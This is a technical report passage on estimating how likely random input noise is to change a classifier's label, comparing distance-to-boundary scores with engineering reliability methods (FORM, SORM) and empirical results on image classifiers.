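A classifier with s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 20 has a margin of −10 at the nominal input (2, 1). Since ‖w‖ is 5, the distance to the boundary is d = 2, and the nearest boundary point is (3.2, 2.6). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes the label with probability Φ(−4), or about 0.003%. With a standard deviation of 2, the probability is Φ(−1), or 16%. Distance still ranks predictions correctly if they all have the same flat boundary and the same isotropic noise.

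The number of inputs, n, does not appear in the formula because errors parallel to a flat boundary do not affect the label. This is why classifiers with many inputs can tolerate large random errors. An isotropic error has a typical length of about σ√n, but its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only σ. For an image of 784 pixels, √n is 28. If σ equals d, the typical error is 28 times as long as the shortest error that changes the label, yet it changes the label only 16% of the time. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, random noise must exceed the adversarial distance by a factor proportional to √n to change the label.

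The formula also gives how far an input must be from the boundary for a given risk tolerance. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, apply it to advice for rejected loan applicants. An applicant advised to earn $500 more may get a raise of $505 or $499.95. If the advice puts the applicant exactly on a flat boundary, normally distributed errors in following it lead to rejection half the time. For a 5% chance of rejection, the advice must aim 1.645σ beyond the boundary. When the boundary isn't flat, Pawelczyk and colleagues approximate the score by a linear function at the recommended point, so the resulting probability is approximate.

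### Unequal and correlated noise

The derivation needs only one alteration if the inputs have different amounts of noise or their errors are correlated. For a covariance matrix Σ, the variance of w · e is wᵀΣw, and the noise's standard deviation along the boundary's normal, the direction at a right angle to it, is

σ⊥ = √(wᵀΣw) / ‖w‖.

The probability is then

P = Φ(−d/σ⊥).

In the example with weights 3 and 4, suppose that the error in each input has a standard deviation of 1. The two inputs may still have correlated errors:

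| Correlation between the errors | σ⊥ | d/σ⊥ | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.72 | 2.77 | 0.28% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 5.0% |

The distance is 2 in every row, and the amount of noise in each input, considered separately, is also the same in every row, but P varies by a factor of 18. Both weights are positive, so errors that tend to have the same sign move the margin in the same direction, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

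Franceschi and colleagues obtain the same dependence by fixing a probability of changing the label and finding how much the noise must grow to reach it. For a flat boundary and normal noise of any covariance, the required scale is proportional to d/σ⊥, up to constants that depend on the chosen probability.

The noise doesn't always have to be normal. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) points out that with many inputs, w · e is a sum of many small contributions. If the errors are independent and no small group of contributions dominates, the central limit theorem makes the sum approximately normal. If a classifier relies mostly on one input, the sum's distribution keeps the shape of that input's noise. Even with many inputs, the approximation is least reliable for very small probabilities.

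### The first-order reliability method

Structural engineers extended the flat-boundary formula to curved boundaries decades ago. The first-order reliability method replaces the curved boundary with a flat one that touches it at the most probable failure point. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

1. Rewrite the uncertain inputs as independent standard normal variables u. For independent normal inputs, this means subtracting each mean and dividing by each standard deviation.
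2. Find the point u* in the failure region that is closest to the origin. The standard normal density falls with distance from the origin, so this is also where failure has the highest density.
3. Replace the boundary with its tangent plane at u*. The distance β = ‖u*‖ then gives the approximation P ≈ Φ(−β).

The nearest boundary point in the original units is often not the most probable one. In the example with weights 3 and 4, suppose the errors are independent, with standard deviations of 2 for the first input and 0.5 for the second. The nearest boundary point to (2, 1) is still (3.2, 2.6), but the most probable boundary point is (5, 1.25). Reaching it takes an error of 1.5 standard deviations in the first input and 0.5 in the second. Its distance from the origin in the new coordinates is √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.58, which gives P = 5.7%. This is exact because the boundary is flat.

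Hasofer and Lind introduced this geometric measure in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974). "Invariant" means that the result doesn't depend on which of several equivalent formulas describes the failure. A simpler approach divides the margin at the mean input by an estimate of the margin's standard deviation, based on its slope there. For the beam with an average load D of 300 kilonewtons and an average strength C of 400, that approach gives a different answer for each way of writing the same condition:

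| Failure condition | Standard deviations to failure | Estimated P |
|---|---|---|
| D − C ≥ 0 | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| D/C − 1 ≥ 0 | 2.36 | 0.9% |
| 1 − C/D ≥ 0 | 1.77 | 3.9% |

All three describe a load at least as large as the strength, so they have the same boundary, and the geometric distance to it is 2 in each case.

The same problem arises with classifiers. For networks with curved boundaries, Han and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the slope of the margin at the nominal input. They calculate the margin from raw scores, but a user could instead take the difference between the predicted probabilities of two labels. Suppose the score margin is −2 and changes at a constant rate of 1 per unit of distance. With σ = 1, the raw scores correctly give P = 2.3%. The difference in probabilities is zero at the same boundary but changes more slowly farther from it, so its slope at the nominal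 input gives a distance of 3.6 and a P of only 0.014%. Measuring the distance to the boundary directly avoids this error.

The standard algorithm for finding the most probable failure point replaces the margin function with a linear approximation, moves to the nearest point on the resulting flat boundary, and repeats until the point stops moving. In two soil-engineering examples in *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), it took six and seven iterations and gave failure probabilities of 0.3% and 0.02%. Random sampling would need many thousands of draws to estimate such small probabilities accurately.

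The method often works well. *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index* (Elishakoff and Hasofer, 1985) compares it with exact solutions for several structures and finds it extremely accurate. In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, three approximate models of a slope gave failure probabilities of 10.7%, 10.9% and 13.0%, all within the uncertainty interval of a random simulation. Because that interval contains estimates that differ by about a fifth, the comparison can't confirm the method's accuracy more closely than that.

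Such tests provide little evidence about boundaries of a different shape. According to *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI*, accuracy can be lower when the boundary curves strongly near the most probable failure point or when there are several such points. Engineers can correct for curvature, but a tangent plane at one point does not account for a second part of the boundary elsewhere.

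### The case against distance

The engineering method uses distance to approximate a probability, while some robustness scores for classifiers use the distance itself. *CERTIFAI* (2019) introduced one such score that works with any classifier. A genetic algorithm generates inputs with a different label and evolves them towards the original input. The score is based on the distance from the original input to the resulting counterfactuals.

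Scher and Trügler dispute that such a score measures robustness in general, even if the search finds the true nearest point. For chance errors, they take robustness to mean a low probability of a changed label. That probability depends on the entire misclassified region and on how the noise is distributed over it, whereas the nearest-boundary distance depends on only one point of that region and, in its usual form, not on the noise at all. Two predictions with the same distance can therefore have different risks, and ranking predictions by distance can put them in the wrong order of risk.

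They illustrate this with three drawings of a classifier with two inputs:

- **Equal risk at different distances.** One input is far from the boundary, but moderately unlikely errors in many directions would change its label. The other is close to the boundary, but only errors in a narrow range of directions would do so. The total probability is the same.
- **Equal distance, different boundary shapes.** Two inputs have identical noise and are equally far from their nearest boundary points. One has a higher risk because the boundary has a different shape around it.
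- **Equal distance, differently oriented noise.** Three inputs are equally far from similar stretches of boundary. Their noise forms ellipses of the same kind, turned in different directions, and the risk is lowest for the input whose noise extends mainly along the boundary.

The formula for unequal noise gives values of P for the last drawing. Suppose that d is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 along the ellipse's long axis and 0.5 along its short axis. P is 16% if the long axis is perpendicular to a flat boundary and 0.003% if it is parallel to the boundary.

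The argument refutes the claim that distance is a generic measure of robustness, because a single counterexample is enough. The drawings can't show how often the two measures disagree for trained classifiers. Scher and Trügler examine that separately in experiments, and they accept that counterfactuals carry some information about robustness.

### A boundary with a right angle

The fog program with two sensors makes the first two drawings concrete, because its boundary consists of two straight walls that meet at a right angle. With the same thresholds and sensor errors as before, let t₁ and t₂ be the distances of the light and humidity readings above their thresholds, in standard deviations:

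t₁ = (x₁ − 50)/5 and t₂ = (x₂ − 90)/2.

If the program returns "fog", the label stays the same only if neither reading drops below its threshold. The first reading stays above with probability Φ(t₁) and the second with probability Φ(t₂). The errors are independent, so the probability of a changed label is

P = 1 − Φ(t₁) · Φ(t₂).

If the program returns "no fog", the probability is the product already calculated for one pair of readings:

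P = Φ(t₁) · Φ(t₂).

From inside the "fog" region, the nearest boundary point is on the closer wall, so the distance is the smaller of t₁ and t₂. If both readings are below their thresholds, the nearest point is the corner, at a distance of √(t₁² + t₂²). If only one is below, the distance is the amount by which it falls short. Scher and Trügler treat the same shape in an appendix, but its printed formulas contain several mistakes, including a missing factor of π in the normal density and final expressions that fix the corner at (1, 2) instead of allowing any position.

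Four pairs of readings show how far distance and risk can diverge:

| Light reading | Humidity | Label | Distance in standard deviations | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 94% | Fog | 2 | 2.3% |
| 60 | 94% | Fog | 2 | 4.5% |
| 42.9 | 87.2% | No fog | 2 | 0.6% |
| 46 | 88.4% | No fog | 1.13 | 4.5% |

With readings of 90 and 94%, only the humidity sensor is likely to change the label. Reducing the light reading to 60 leaves the distance at 2 but puts the input two standard deviations from both thresholds. Either sensor can now change the label, which almost doubles the risk. The probability of a change is 2 · 0.0228 − 0.0005, where 0.0005 is the probability that both readings drop below their thresholds at once.

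Readings of 42.9 and 87.2% are also two standard deviations from the boundary, but the nearest boundary point is the tip of the corner. The label changes only if the errors in both readings are large enough, so the risk is only 0.6%. Readings of 46 and 88.4% are much closer to the tip, and their risk is 4.5%, the same as for readings two standard deviations from both walls. A ranking by distance would treat the first three predictions as equally robust and the last as clearly the least robust.

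### Why the density at the nearest point doesn't help

One possible fix is to replace the distance with the noise density at the nearest boundary point. This partly accounts for the noise's direction and ranks the differently oriented ellipses correctly, but Scher and Trügler show that it fails for their other two drawings.

The fog program shows that the density at the nearest boundary point does not determine the risk. Readings of (90, 94%) and (60, 94%) have the same density at their nearest boundary points, but one risk is twice the other. Readings of (46, 88.4%) and (60, 94%) have equal risks, but the density at the nearest point is almost four times as high for the first. The risk depends on the volume beyond the boundary and the density throughout that volume, which cannot be determined from the nearest point alone.

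Scoring risk by the noise density at the nearest boundary point can rank a riskier prediction as safer when predictions have different amounts of noise, even if the boundary is flat. Suppose a classifier has two input features, the boundary is a distance of 2 away, and the noise is Gaussian and isotropic. Increasing the noise's standard deviation σ from 2 to 5 raises the probability P of crossing the boundary from 16% to 34%. But the density at the nearest point falls from 0.024 to 0.006, because the same total probability is spread over a larger area.

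Another option is to measure distance in units of the noise, as the first-order reliability method does. This handles noise of different sizes and directions and gives the exact probability for a flat boundary. Scher and Trügler object that the boundary can still be at different distances in different directions. The table supports this objection, since its distances are already in standard deviations, yet the first-order method gives 2.3% for each of the first three pairs of readings. That is correct for the first pair, about half the true value for the second and almost four times the true value for the third.

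Nor does the problem require a curved boundary. Scher and Trügler exempt linear classifiers from their objection about boundary shape, but the exemption holds only when there are two labels. A linear classifier with three labels has a flat wall between the reference label and each of its two rivals, and the nominal input can be close to both. Han and colleagues derive the exact probability for any number of labels under isotropic Gaussian noise. If d₁, d₂, …, d_m are the distances to the walls, each extended indefinitely, then

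P = 1 − Φ_R(d₁/σ, d₂/σ, …, d_m/σ).

Φ_R is the probability that m standard normal variables with correlation matrix R all stay at or below the listed values. Each correlation is the cosine of the angle between the shortest paths from the input to two of the walls. If these paths are all at right angles to each other, the correlations are zero and the formula reduces to the product used for the fog program.

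If two walls are each two standard deviations from the input, P ranges from 2.3% if they coincide to 4.6% if they are parallel and on opposite sides of the input. Han and colleagues found that the walls of trained networks, approximated as flat, are usually far from perpendicular, so multiplying the separate probabilities would give the wrong answer. They calculate Φ_R by sampling instead. With ten labels, this involves only nine variables, even if the input is an image with hundreds of pixels.

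## How many unlikely directions add up to a large risk

The nearest boundary point lies in one direction from the nominal input, but noise can push the input in any direction. Scher and Trügler argue that many individually unlikely errors can therefore add up to a substantial risk. For isotropic Gaussian noise, we can make this claim exact by splitting each error into a direction and a length.

### Direction and length

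The density of isotropic Gaussian noise depends only on an error's length, so every direction is equally likely and the direction is independent of the length. An error can therefore be written as

e = σ · R · A,

where A is a random direction (an arrow of length 1) and R is the length in standard deviations. The misclassification probability is then an average over directions:

P = E_A [ Pr( s(x + σRA) ≥ 0, given A ) ].

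For each direction, the inner probability is the chance that the error's length puts the input in the misclassified region. Structural engineers have used this decomposition for decades. *Probability Integration by Directional Simulation* (Bjerager, 1988) proposes methods based on it that can be used to check the results of simpler approximations.

With n inputs, R is the square root of the sum of n squared standard normal variables. It follows the chi distribution with n degrees of freedom, whose cumulative function is written F_n here. If a straight line from the nominal input in direction a enters the misclassified region at distance r(a) and never leaves it, the inner probability is 1 − F_n(r(a)/σ). For two inputs, this has a simple form:

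Pr(length exceeds r) = exp(−r² / 2σ²).

A line can also enter the region and then leave it. *Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (Cheng, Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) handles this case by alternately adding and subtracting the cumulative function at each crossing. If the label changes at 2σ and changes back at 3σ, the line's contribution with two inputs is exp(−2) − exp(−4.5), or 12.4%.

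Any single direction, including the one toward the nearest boundary point, has probability zero. Risk comes only from sets of directions that make up a positive share of the total. Each set contributes its share multiplied by the average chance that noise in those directions is large enough to cross the boundary.

When a flat boundary in two dimensions is 2σ away, an error pointing straight at it reaches it with probability 13.5%. At 45 degrees to that path, the boundary is 2.83σ away and the probability is 1.8%. At 60 degrees the probability is 0.03%, and half of all directions never reach the boundary. The average over all directions is 2.3%, which matches the flat-boundary formula. Half of that risk comes from errors within 16 degrees of the shortest path, which make up about 9% of all directions.

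### Two regions with the same risk

Suppose two classifiers each take two inputs, with σ = 1. For the first, an error changes the label only if it falls within a wedge of 14.4 degrees and has a length of at least 1.18. For the second, an error in any direction changes the label if it is longer than 2.80.

| Share of directions | Distance at which the label changes | Chance of going that far | P | Flat-boundary estimate from the distance alone |
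|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.18 | 50% | 2% | 11.9% |
| 100% | 2.80 | 2% | 2% | 0.26% |

The risks are equal because the second region covers 25 times as many directions, while the chance of going far enough in each is 25 times smaller. Each 14.4-degree wedge of the second region contributes only 0.08%, but 25 of them fill the circle, for a total of 2%. Someone who knew only the distances to the boundaries would consider the second classifier much safer. The flat-boundary formula puts its risk about 46 times lower than the first one's, because it overestimates the first risk and underestimates the second.

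### Why the picture changes with many inputs

With two inputs, error lengths vary a lot, and short errors are common. With many inputs, nearly all errors are close to the typical length of σ√n, because the standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7σ however large n is. For an image of 784 pixels, about 95% of errors are between 26.6σ and 29.4σ long.

With many inputs, a label change close to the nominal input may contribute almost nothing. The band between 2σ and 3σ contributed 12.4% in its direction with two inputs, but it contributes practically zero with 100 because errors that short almost never occur. If the boundary has no fine structure at the scale of σ, P is approximately the share of directions in which the label is different at a distance of σ√n.

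If a flat boundary is 3σ away from a 784-pixel image, an error of typical length crosses it whenever the error's direction is within about 84 degrees of the shortest path to the boundary. Only 0.135% of directions are that close, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. Fewer than one in a million is within 80 degrees of the shortest path.

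### A box with two walls for each input

Many separate boundaries can raise the risk even if each is unlikely to be crossed. Suppose a classifier keeps its label only while every input stays within 3σ of its nominal value. The region with the original label is a box, with two walls for each input. Each input stays between its walls with probability 1 − 2Φ(−3) = 99.73%, and the errors are independent, so

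P = 1 − 0.9973ⁿ.

The nearest-boundary distance is 3σ regardless of n.

| Inputs | P | Sum of the walls' separate probabilities | Wall distance that would keep P at 0.27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 3.0σ |
| 10 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.6σ |
| 100 | 24% | 27% | 4.2σ |
| 1,000 | 93% | 270% | 4.7σ |

With 1,000 inputs, noise usually pushes at least one of them beyond three standard deviations. Moving the boundary from 3σ to 4.7σ in every direction would reduce the risk to what it was for one input at 3σ. The tail of the normal distribution falls so steeply that a moderate increase in distance compensates for a thousandfold increase in the number of directions.

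### When adding fails

Simple addition can overestimate P, as the third column of the table shows, because it counts twice any error that crosses two walls, even though the label changes only once. The sum is therefore an upper limit on P, and it is informative only while it is small. Once it exceeds 100%, it can't be a probability.

Overlap matters far more if the walls face the same way. Take 100 walls, each 3σ from the nominal input and each crossed with probability 0.135%. The sum is always 13.5%, but P depends on the angles between the shortest paths to the walls:

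- If the paths are all perpendicular to each other, P is 12.6%.
- If every pair of paths is 8 degrees apart, which is possible in a space with at least 100 dimensions, P is about 0.3%.
- If the walls coincide, P is 0.135%.

When the directions to any two walls are 8 degrees apart, the distances that an error travels towards them have a correlation of 0.99. An error that crosses one wall is likely to cross many others, so adding 99 walls to the first only about doubles the risk.

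Walls that are farther away also add little when P is small. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) test their method on a system with two standard normal variables that fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first wall contributes 0.0032% to the failure probability and the second 0.00003%, so it would take about 110 walls at 5σ, with little overlap, to match one at 4σ. Their reference value, estimated from 100 million random draws, isn't precise enough to distinguish the total from the first wall's contribution alone. Many directions raise the risk substantially only if the boundary in those directions isn't much farther away than the nearest point.

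Dividing the input space by direction avoids the double counting that can occur when walls overlap. Kanjilal and Bect split the space into cones that extend outwards from the origin, where the mean of the noise lies. Every error belongs to exactly one cone, so the failure probabilities of the cones add up to P without any correction.

### The range of risk at a fixed distance

If the nearest boundary point is at distance d, no error shorter than d can change the label. The highest possible risk arises when every longer error does:

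P_max = 1 − F_n(d/σ).

At one extreme, the region with the original label is a ball around the nominal input. At the other extreme, the misclassified region is a thin spike that reaches to within distance d of that input. Making the spike thinner can bring P as close to zero as desired without changing d.

A cone is a convenient model of a spike. In the last column below, the label changes only for errors beyond 3σ and within 10 degrees of one direction.

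| Inputs | Everything beyond 3σ misclassified | Flat boundary at 3σ | Cone of 10 degrees beginning at 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.135% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 0.135% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 53% | 0.135% | 0.000001% |

The ball's risk rises with the number of inputs because errors get longer, reaching 98% with 20 inputs. The cone's risk falls because the same angle covers a rapidly shrinking share of directions, from 5.6% with two inputs to 0.8% with three and about two in 100 million with ten. At ten inputs, a distance of 3σ is therefore compatible with risks that differ by a factor of about 50 million, and a narrower cone would make that factor larger.

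Inferring the distance to the nearest boundary from P is just as unreliable. For a 784-pixel image, a P of 2% is compatible with any distance from almost zero to about 29σ, while the flat-boundary formula gives 2.05σ.

Knowing that one of the regions is convex narrows the range of possible values for P. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the region with the original label is convex, as with the box and the ball, everything beyond the tangent plane at the nearest boundary point is misclassified, so P is at least Φ(−d/σ). If the misclassified region is convex, it lies beyond that plane, so P is at most Φ(−d/σ). The right-angled boundary of the two-sensor fog program illustrated both cases.

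In a classifier with linear scores, the region for each label is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex. The flat-boundary formula can therefore underestimate such a classifier's risk under isotropic Gaussian noise but never overestimate it. For a neural network, the formula can err in either direction.

### The second-order reliability method

The first-order reliability method approximates the boundary with a tangent plane at the nearest point, and the second-order method also includes the boundary's curvature there. Breitung's *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals* (1984) showed that the first-order approximation can have large relative errors. The second-order approximation becomes exact in the limit as the distance to the boundary grows.

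Measure everything in standard deviations, with β = d/σ. Let v be the component of the error along the shortest path to the boundary, and let y₁, …, y_{n−1} be the components at right angles to it. Near the nearest point, the boundary is approximately

v = β + ½ (κ₁y₁² + κ₂y₂² + … + κ_{n−1}y_{n−1}²).

The κᵢ are the boundary's principal curvatures, one for each sideways direction. The boundary bends away from the input in directions where κᵢ is positive and towards it where κᵢ is negative.

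Adhikari (2004), in *Reliability Analysis Using Parabolic Failure Surface Approximation*, shows how the approximation follows from this shape. For given sideways errors, the boundary is at a distance of β + u, where u is the sum of the curvature terms. The chance of crossing it is Φ(−β − u), which is roughly Φ(−β) · exp(−βu) if β is large. The average of exp(−βκy²/2) over a standard normal y is 1/√(1 + βκ). Because the sideways errors are independent, these averages multiply:

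P ≈ Φ(−β) · 1/√(1 + βκ₁) · 1/√(1 + βκ₂) · … · 1/√(1 + βκ_{n−1}).

Suppose the boundary is 3σ away and bends towards the input with a curvature of 0.01/σ in 100 directions, so each κᵢ is −0.01. Each direction then multiplies the estimate by 1/√0.97, or about 1.015. One direction alone would raise the estimate by only 1.5%, but all 100 together multiply it by 4.6, from 0.135% to 0.62%.

The typical sideways error explains the size of this effect. The squares of 100 standard normal errors add up to about 100, so the boundary typically curves ½ · 0.01 · 100 = 0.5 standard deviations toward the input. This reduces its effective distance from 3σ to 2.5σ, and Φ(−2.5) is also 0.62%. If the boundary curved away by the same amount, the effective distance would be 3.5σ and the risk about 0.02%. Curvature too slight to notice in a drawing of any two dimensions can therefore multiply the risk by almost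 five or divide it by almost six, depending on which way the boundary bends.

When several boundary points are equally near, engineers apply the correction at each and add the results. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, works through a case with two such points. In this report's notation, the margin function is s(x) = x₁x₂ − β²/2, the nominal input is (0, 0) and σ is 1. The misclassified region has two separate pieces, one where both inputs are large and positive and one where both are large and negative. Each piece bends away from the input with curvature 1/β, so its correction factor is 1/√2, and the two estimates add up to √2 · Φ(−β).

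For β = 3, that total is 0.191%. Averaging over directions gives an exact value of 0.187%, so the second-order estimate is 2% too high. A single tangent plane gives 0.135% and two give 0.27%. The expression Breitung prints as the exact probability gives 0.204%, because it is the density of the product x₁x₂ at the threshold instead of the probability of exceeding it. The two become equal in the limit of large β, so his conclusion about that limit still holds.

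*Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) derives the same product of curvature factors for power grids from the theory of large deviations, which deals with the probabilities of extreme events. The approach extends to noise drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions by estimating the probability for each component separately and adding the results.

### Where the curvature formula breaks down

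The formula requires 1 + βκ to be positive in every direction. At a distance of 3σ, it fails when a curvature reaches −1/3 per σ. A boundary with that curvature follows the surface of a ball around the input, so its points are all equally near and no single one dominates. The formula then gives an infinite probability, although the true value with two inputs is 1.1%. Just before that limit, at a curvature of −0.333 per σ, the formula gives 4.3% with two inputs, about four times the highest risk any boundary at that distance can have.

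More elaborate versions have similar limits. *SORM*, in the documentation of the uncertainty calculation library OpenTURNS, attributes to Hohenbichler a formula that replaces β in each factor with φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the standard normal density. For β = 3, this ratio is 3.28, so the curvature must stay above −0.305/σ. A third formula, by Tvedt, requires the curvature to stay above −0.25/σ.

Adhikari considers Hohenbichler's version possibly the best simple formula available, but he assumes that the boundary bends away from the input. In the example with 100 directions, Hohenbichler's version is more accurate when the boundary does bend away. The true value is 0.024%, and Hohenbichler's version gives 0.027% while Breitung's formula gives 0.031%. When the boundary bends towards the input, Breitung's formula is almost exact, but Hohenbichler's version gives 0.72%.

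A large number of directions causes a different failure, even if each curvature is tiny. Adhikari derives a separate approximation for this case. With many sideways errors, the sum of the curvature terms is itself nearly normal, which gives

P ≈ Φ( −(β + ½ Σκᵢ) / √(1 + ½ Σκᵢ²) ).

The derivation again assumes a boundary that bends away, but the argument works equally well for small negative curvatures. With β = 3 and κᵢ = −0.01, the two formulas soon diverge:

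| Sideways directions with this curvature | Breitung's product | Approximation for many directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62% | 0.63% |
| 200 | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 400 | 60% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 555,000% | 97% |

The product relies on the misclassification probability growing exponentially as the boundary gets closer. This approximation is accurate for small shifts far out in the tail. With 1,000 directions, however, the typical shift is 5σ, which moves the boundary from 3σ in front of the nominal input to 2σ behind it. Most noisy inputs are then misclassified, and the probability can't keep growing exponentially. This doesn't contradict Breitung's proof, which keeps the number of inputs fixed while the distance to the boundary increases.

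Even the second approximation assumes that the boundary keeps the same quadratic shape far from the point where its curvature is measured. With 100 sideways directions, a typical error lands 10σ to the side of the shortest path, more than three times the distance to the boundary. Both formulas overestimate the risk if the boundary flattens out before then, and underestimate it if the boundary bends more sharply. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) also warns that first- and second-order methods become less effective when the boundary is irregular.

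The second-order method also fails when the boundary is made of flat pieces. The nearest point usually lies in the interior of one piece, where every curvature is zero, so the second-order estimate is identical to the first-order one. For the box with 100 inputs, a calculation at one wall gives 0.135%, while the true risk is 24%. Many neural networks have such boundaries because their activation functions are made of straight segments. These boundaries bend only where flat pieces meet, and measuring curvature at a single point misses those bends.

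Kanjilal and Bect note that first- and second-order methods can handle several failure regions, but only after someone has found the important points in each. For the box, the 200 nearest points are known in advance, and adding their contributions gives 27%, reasonably close to the true 24%. For a classifier with an unknown boundary, a search that finds one nearest point does not show how many others there are.

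## The shape of the misclassified region in trained networks

Under isotropic Gaussian noise, the nearest-boundary distance determines P if the misclassified region is roughly a half-space, but not if the region surrounds the input, as in the box example. The region's shape in trained networks has to be determined empirically, and researchers have studied it mainly on image classifiers.

### Long noise with a small effect

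Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through an example with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.1 · √3,072 = 5.54. Suppose that 1% of noisy copies of an image receive a wrong label. If the boundary is flat, solving the flat-boundary formula for the distance gives

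d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(P) = 0.1 · 2.33 = 0.23.

A well-chosen change of 0.23 is therefore enough to cause an error, although 99% of random changes about 24 times as long do not.

The risk depends only on the noise's component perpendicular to the boundary, so the number of inputs changes the length of the noise but not the risk. With three inputs, noise of the same σ would have a typical length of 0.17, shorter than the distance to the boundary, but the risk would still be 1%.

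Ford and colleagues use the same formula to calculate that, for a flat boundary, even with σ = 0.6, the error rate in noise would have to be below one in 10¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 units away. Changes of that size are almost imperceptible in ImageNet photographs. A network that is not nearly perfect in heavy noise could resist them only if its boundary were far from flat.

### How much curvature the rule allows

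Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, examine how curved a boundary can be before noise robustness stops growing with √n. They draw a line through the input in a random direction and measure the distance to the nearest point on it, on either side, where the label changes. For a flat boundary, this distance is d divided by the cosine of the angle between the line and the boundary's normal. The cosine is typically around 1/√n, so the distance is around √n · d. For the ImageNet networks they tested, √n is about 400.

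If an attacker can freely combine m random directions in an n-dimensional input space, the shortest alteration that changes the label has length about √(n/m) · d, where d is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. When m is 1% of n, this length is only 10d, so an attacker confined to a small random subspace can still find short alterations.

To extend these results to curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues fit balls inside the regions on both sides. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there. If q is the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary between two labels, the curvature is κ = 1/q. The √(n/m) rule holds, up to constants, if

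κ · d ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/n),

where ζ is close to 1 when m is large and greater when m is small.

The condition is needed because a random line usually meets the boundary far to the side of the nearest point. At a sideways distance of √n · d, a boundary with curvature κ lies about ½κnd² from its tangent plane. This is small compared with d only if κnd is small. For a single random direction and 150,000 inputs, the condition requires the boundary to bend no more sharply than a sphere of radius 750,000 · d.

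The experiments cover four networks, with 1,000 images each. When the attacker could use 1% of the dimensions, the shortest alteration found was on average 1.04 times the predicted length for two ImageNet networks, 1.05 times for an MNIST network and 1.10 times for a CIFAR-10 network. The ratio varied much more between individual MNIST images, with a standard deviation of 0.34, partly because 1% of their dimensions is about eight directions.

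These results are consistent with nearly flat boundaries, but they come from attacks that search a subspace, not from random noise. Random noise corresponds to m = 1, where the curvature condition is strictest. Fawzi and colleagues made a rough estimate of curvature from plane sections of one network's boundary and found that the boundary met the condition when m was a thousandth of n. The sections were almost flat except at junctions where the boundaries with two different rival labels met. The condition excludes these junctions because it applies to each pair of labels separately, but a second boundary nearby still adds to P.

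Franceschi and colleagues use a looser condition that allows corners. Within a certain radius of the input, the boundary only has to stay between two planes parallel to its tangent plane, at distances of (1 − γ)d and (1 + γ)d from the input. Apart from noise that lands outside this radius, P is then between Φ(−(1 + γ)d/σ) and Φ(−(1 − γ)d/σ). For d = 3σ and γ = 0.1, that range is 0.05% to 0.35%, so the risk can vary by a factor of seven even when the boundary stays within 10% of the flat one. The radius must be on the order of √n · d, much larger than the distance to the boundary.

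They tested their prediction on 200 ImageNet photographs and the network VGG-19. For each image, they increased the noise until 1.5% of draws changed the network's label, using several kinds of uniform noise, some concentrated on a few pixels and some spread over the whole image. They had estimated the prediction's one fitted constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. The prediction closely matched the VGG-19 results without refitting, which is good evidence that the network's boundary behaves like a flat one under such noise.

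Agreement was weaker when Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels. They predicted that the noise needed for a 15% risk would be between ½√n and 2√n times d. This was roughly right across 30,000 images, but photographs with many white pixels sometimes needed more noise than predicted. The prediction assumes that the noise has no special orientation relative to the boundary, which may not hold for noise on white pixels because they often belong to the background.

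### A direct test of the half-space model

Ford and colleagues compared each test image's robustness to noise with its distance d from the nearest misclassified input. To measure robustness, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies of the image received a wrong label. To estimate d, they used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping the total change within a limit. If the misclassified region is a half-space, d = 2.33σ.

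The CIFAR-10 networks included one with ordinary training, one trained on images with added noise and one trained on adversarial examples. The ImageNet networks were an ordinary one and a noise-trained one. Most of the plotted points were close to the half-space line, so the adversarial examples were about as near as they would be if the decision boundary were flat.

Each point in the plot shows the medians for 50 images, which can hide large deviations in individual images. The search also stopped at a distance of 1 (σ = 0.43 on the half-space line), so it couldn't measure how far away the errors were for more robust images. Even within that distance, the search may have missed closer errors, so the true distances may be shorter than the plotted ones.

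Ford and colleagues give more detail for a few images. The last column of the table shows the risk calculated for a flat boundary at the same distance as the error they found.

| Image | σ | Noisy copies with a wrong label | Distance predicted by the half-space model | Distance of the error found | Risk from a flat boundary at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labelled "frog" under noise | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.081 | 0.159 | 0.004% |
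| ImageNet panda, labelled "miniature poodle" under noise | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.246 | 0.189 | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 example from the appendix | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 | 0.8% |

One of the figures in the first row is probably wrong in the original, because an error rate of 0.21% implies a distance of 0.115, while a distance of 0.081 implies an error rate of about 2.1%. The prediction in the third row follows from the error rate in the appendix.

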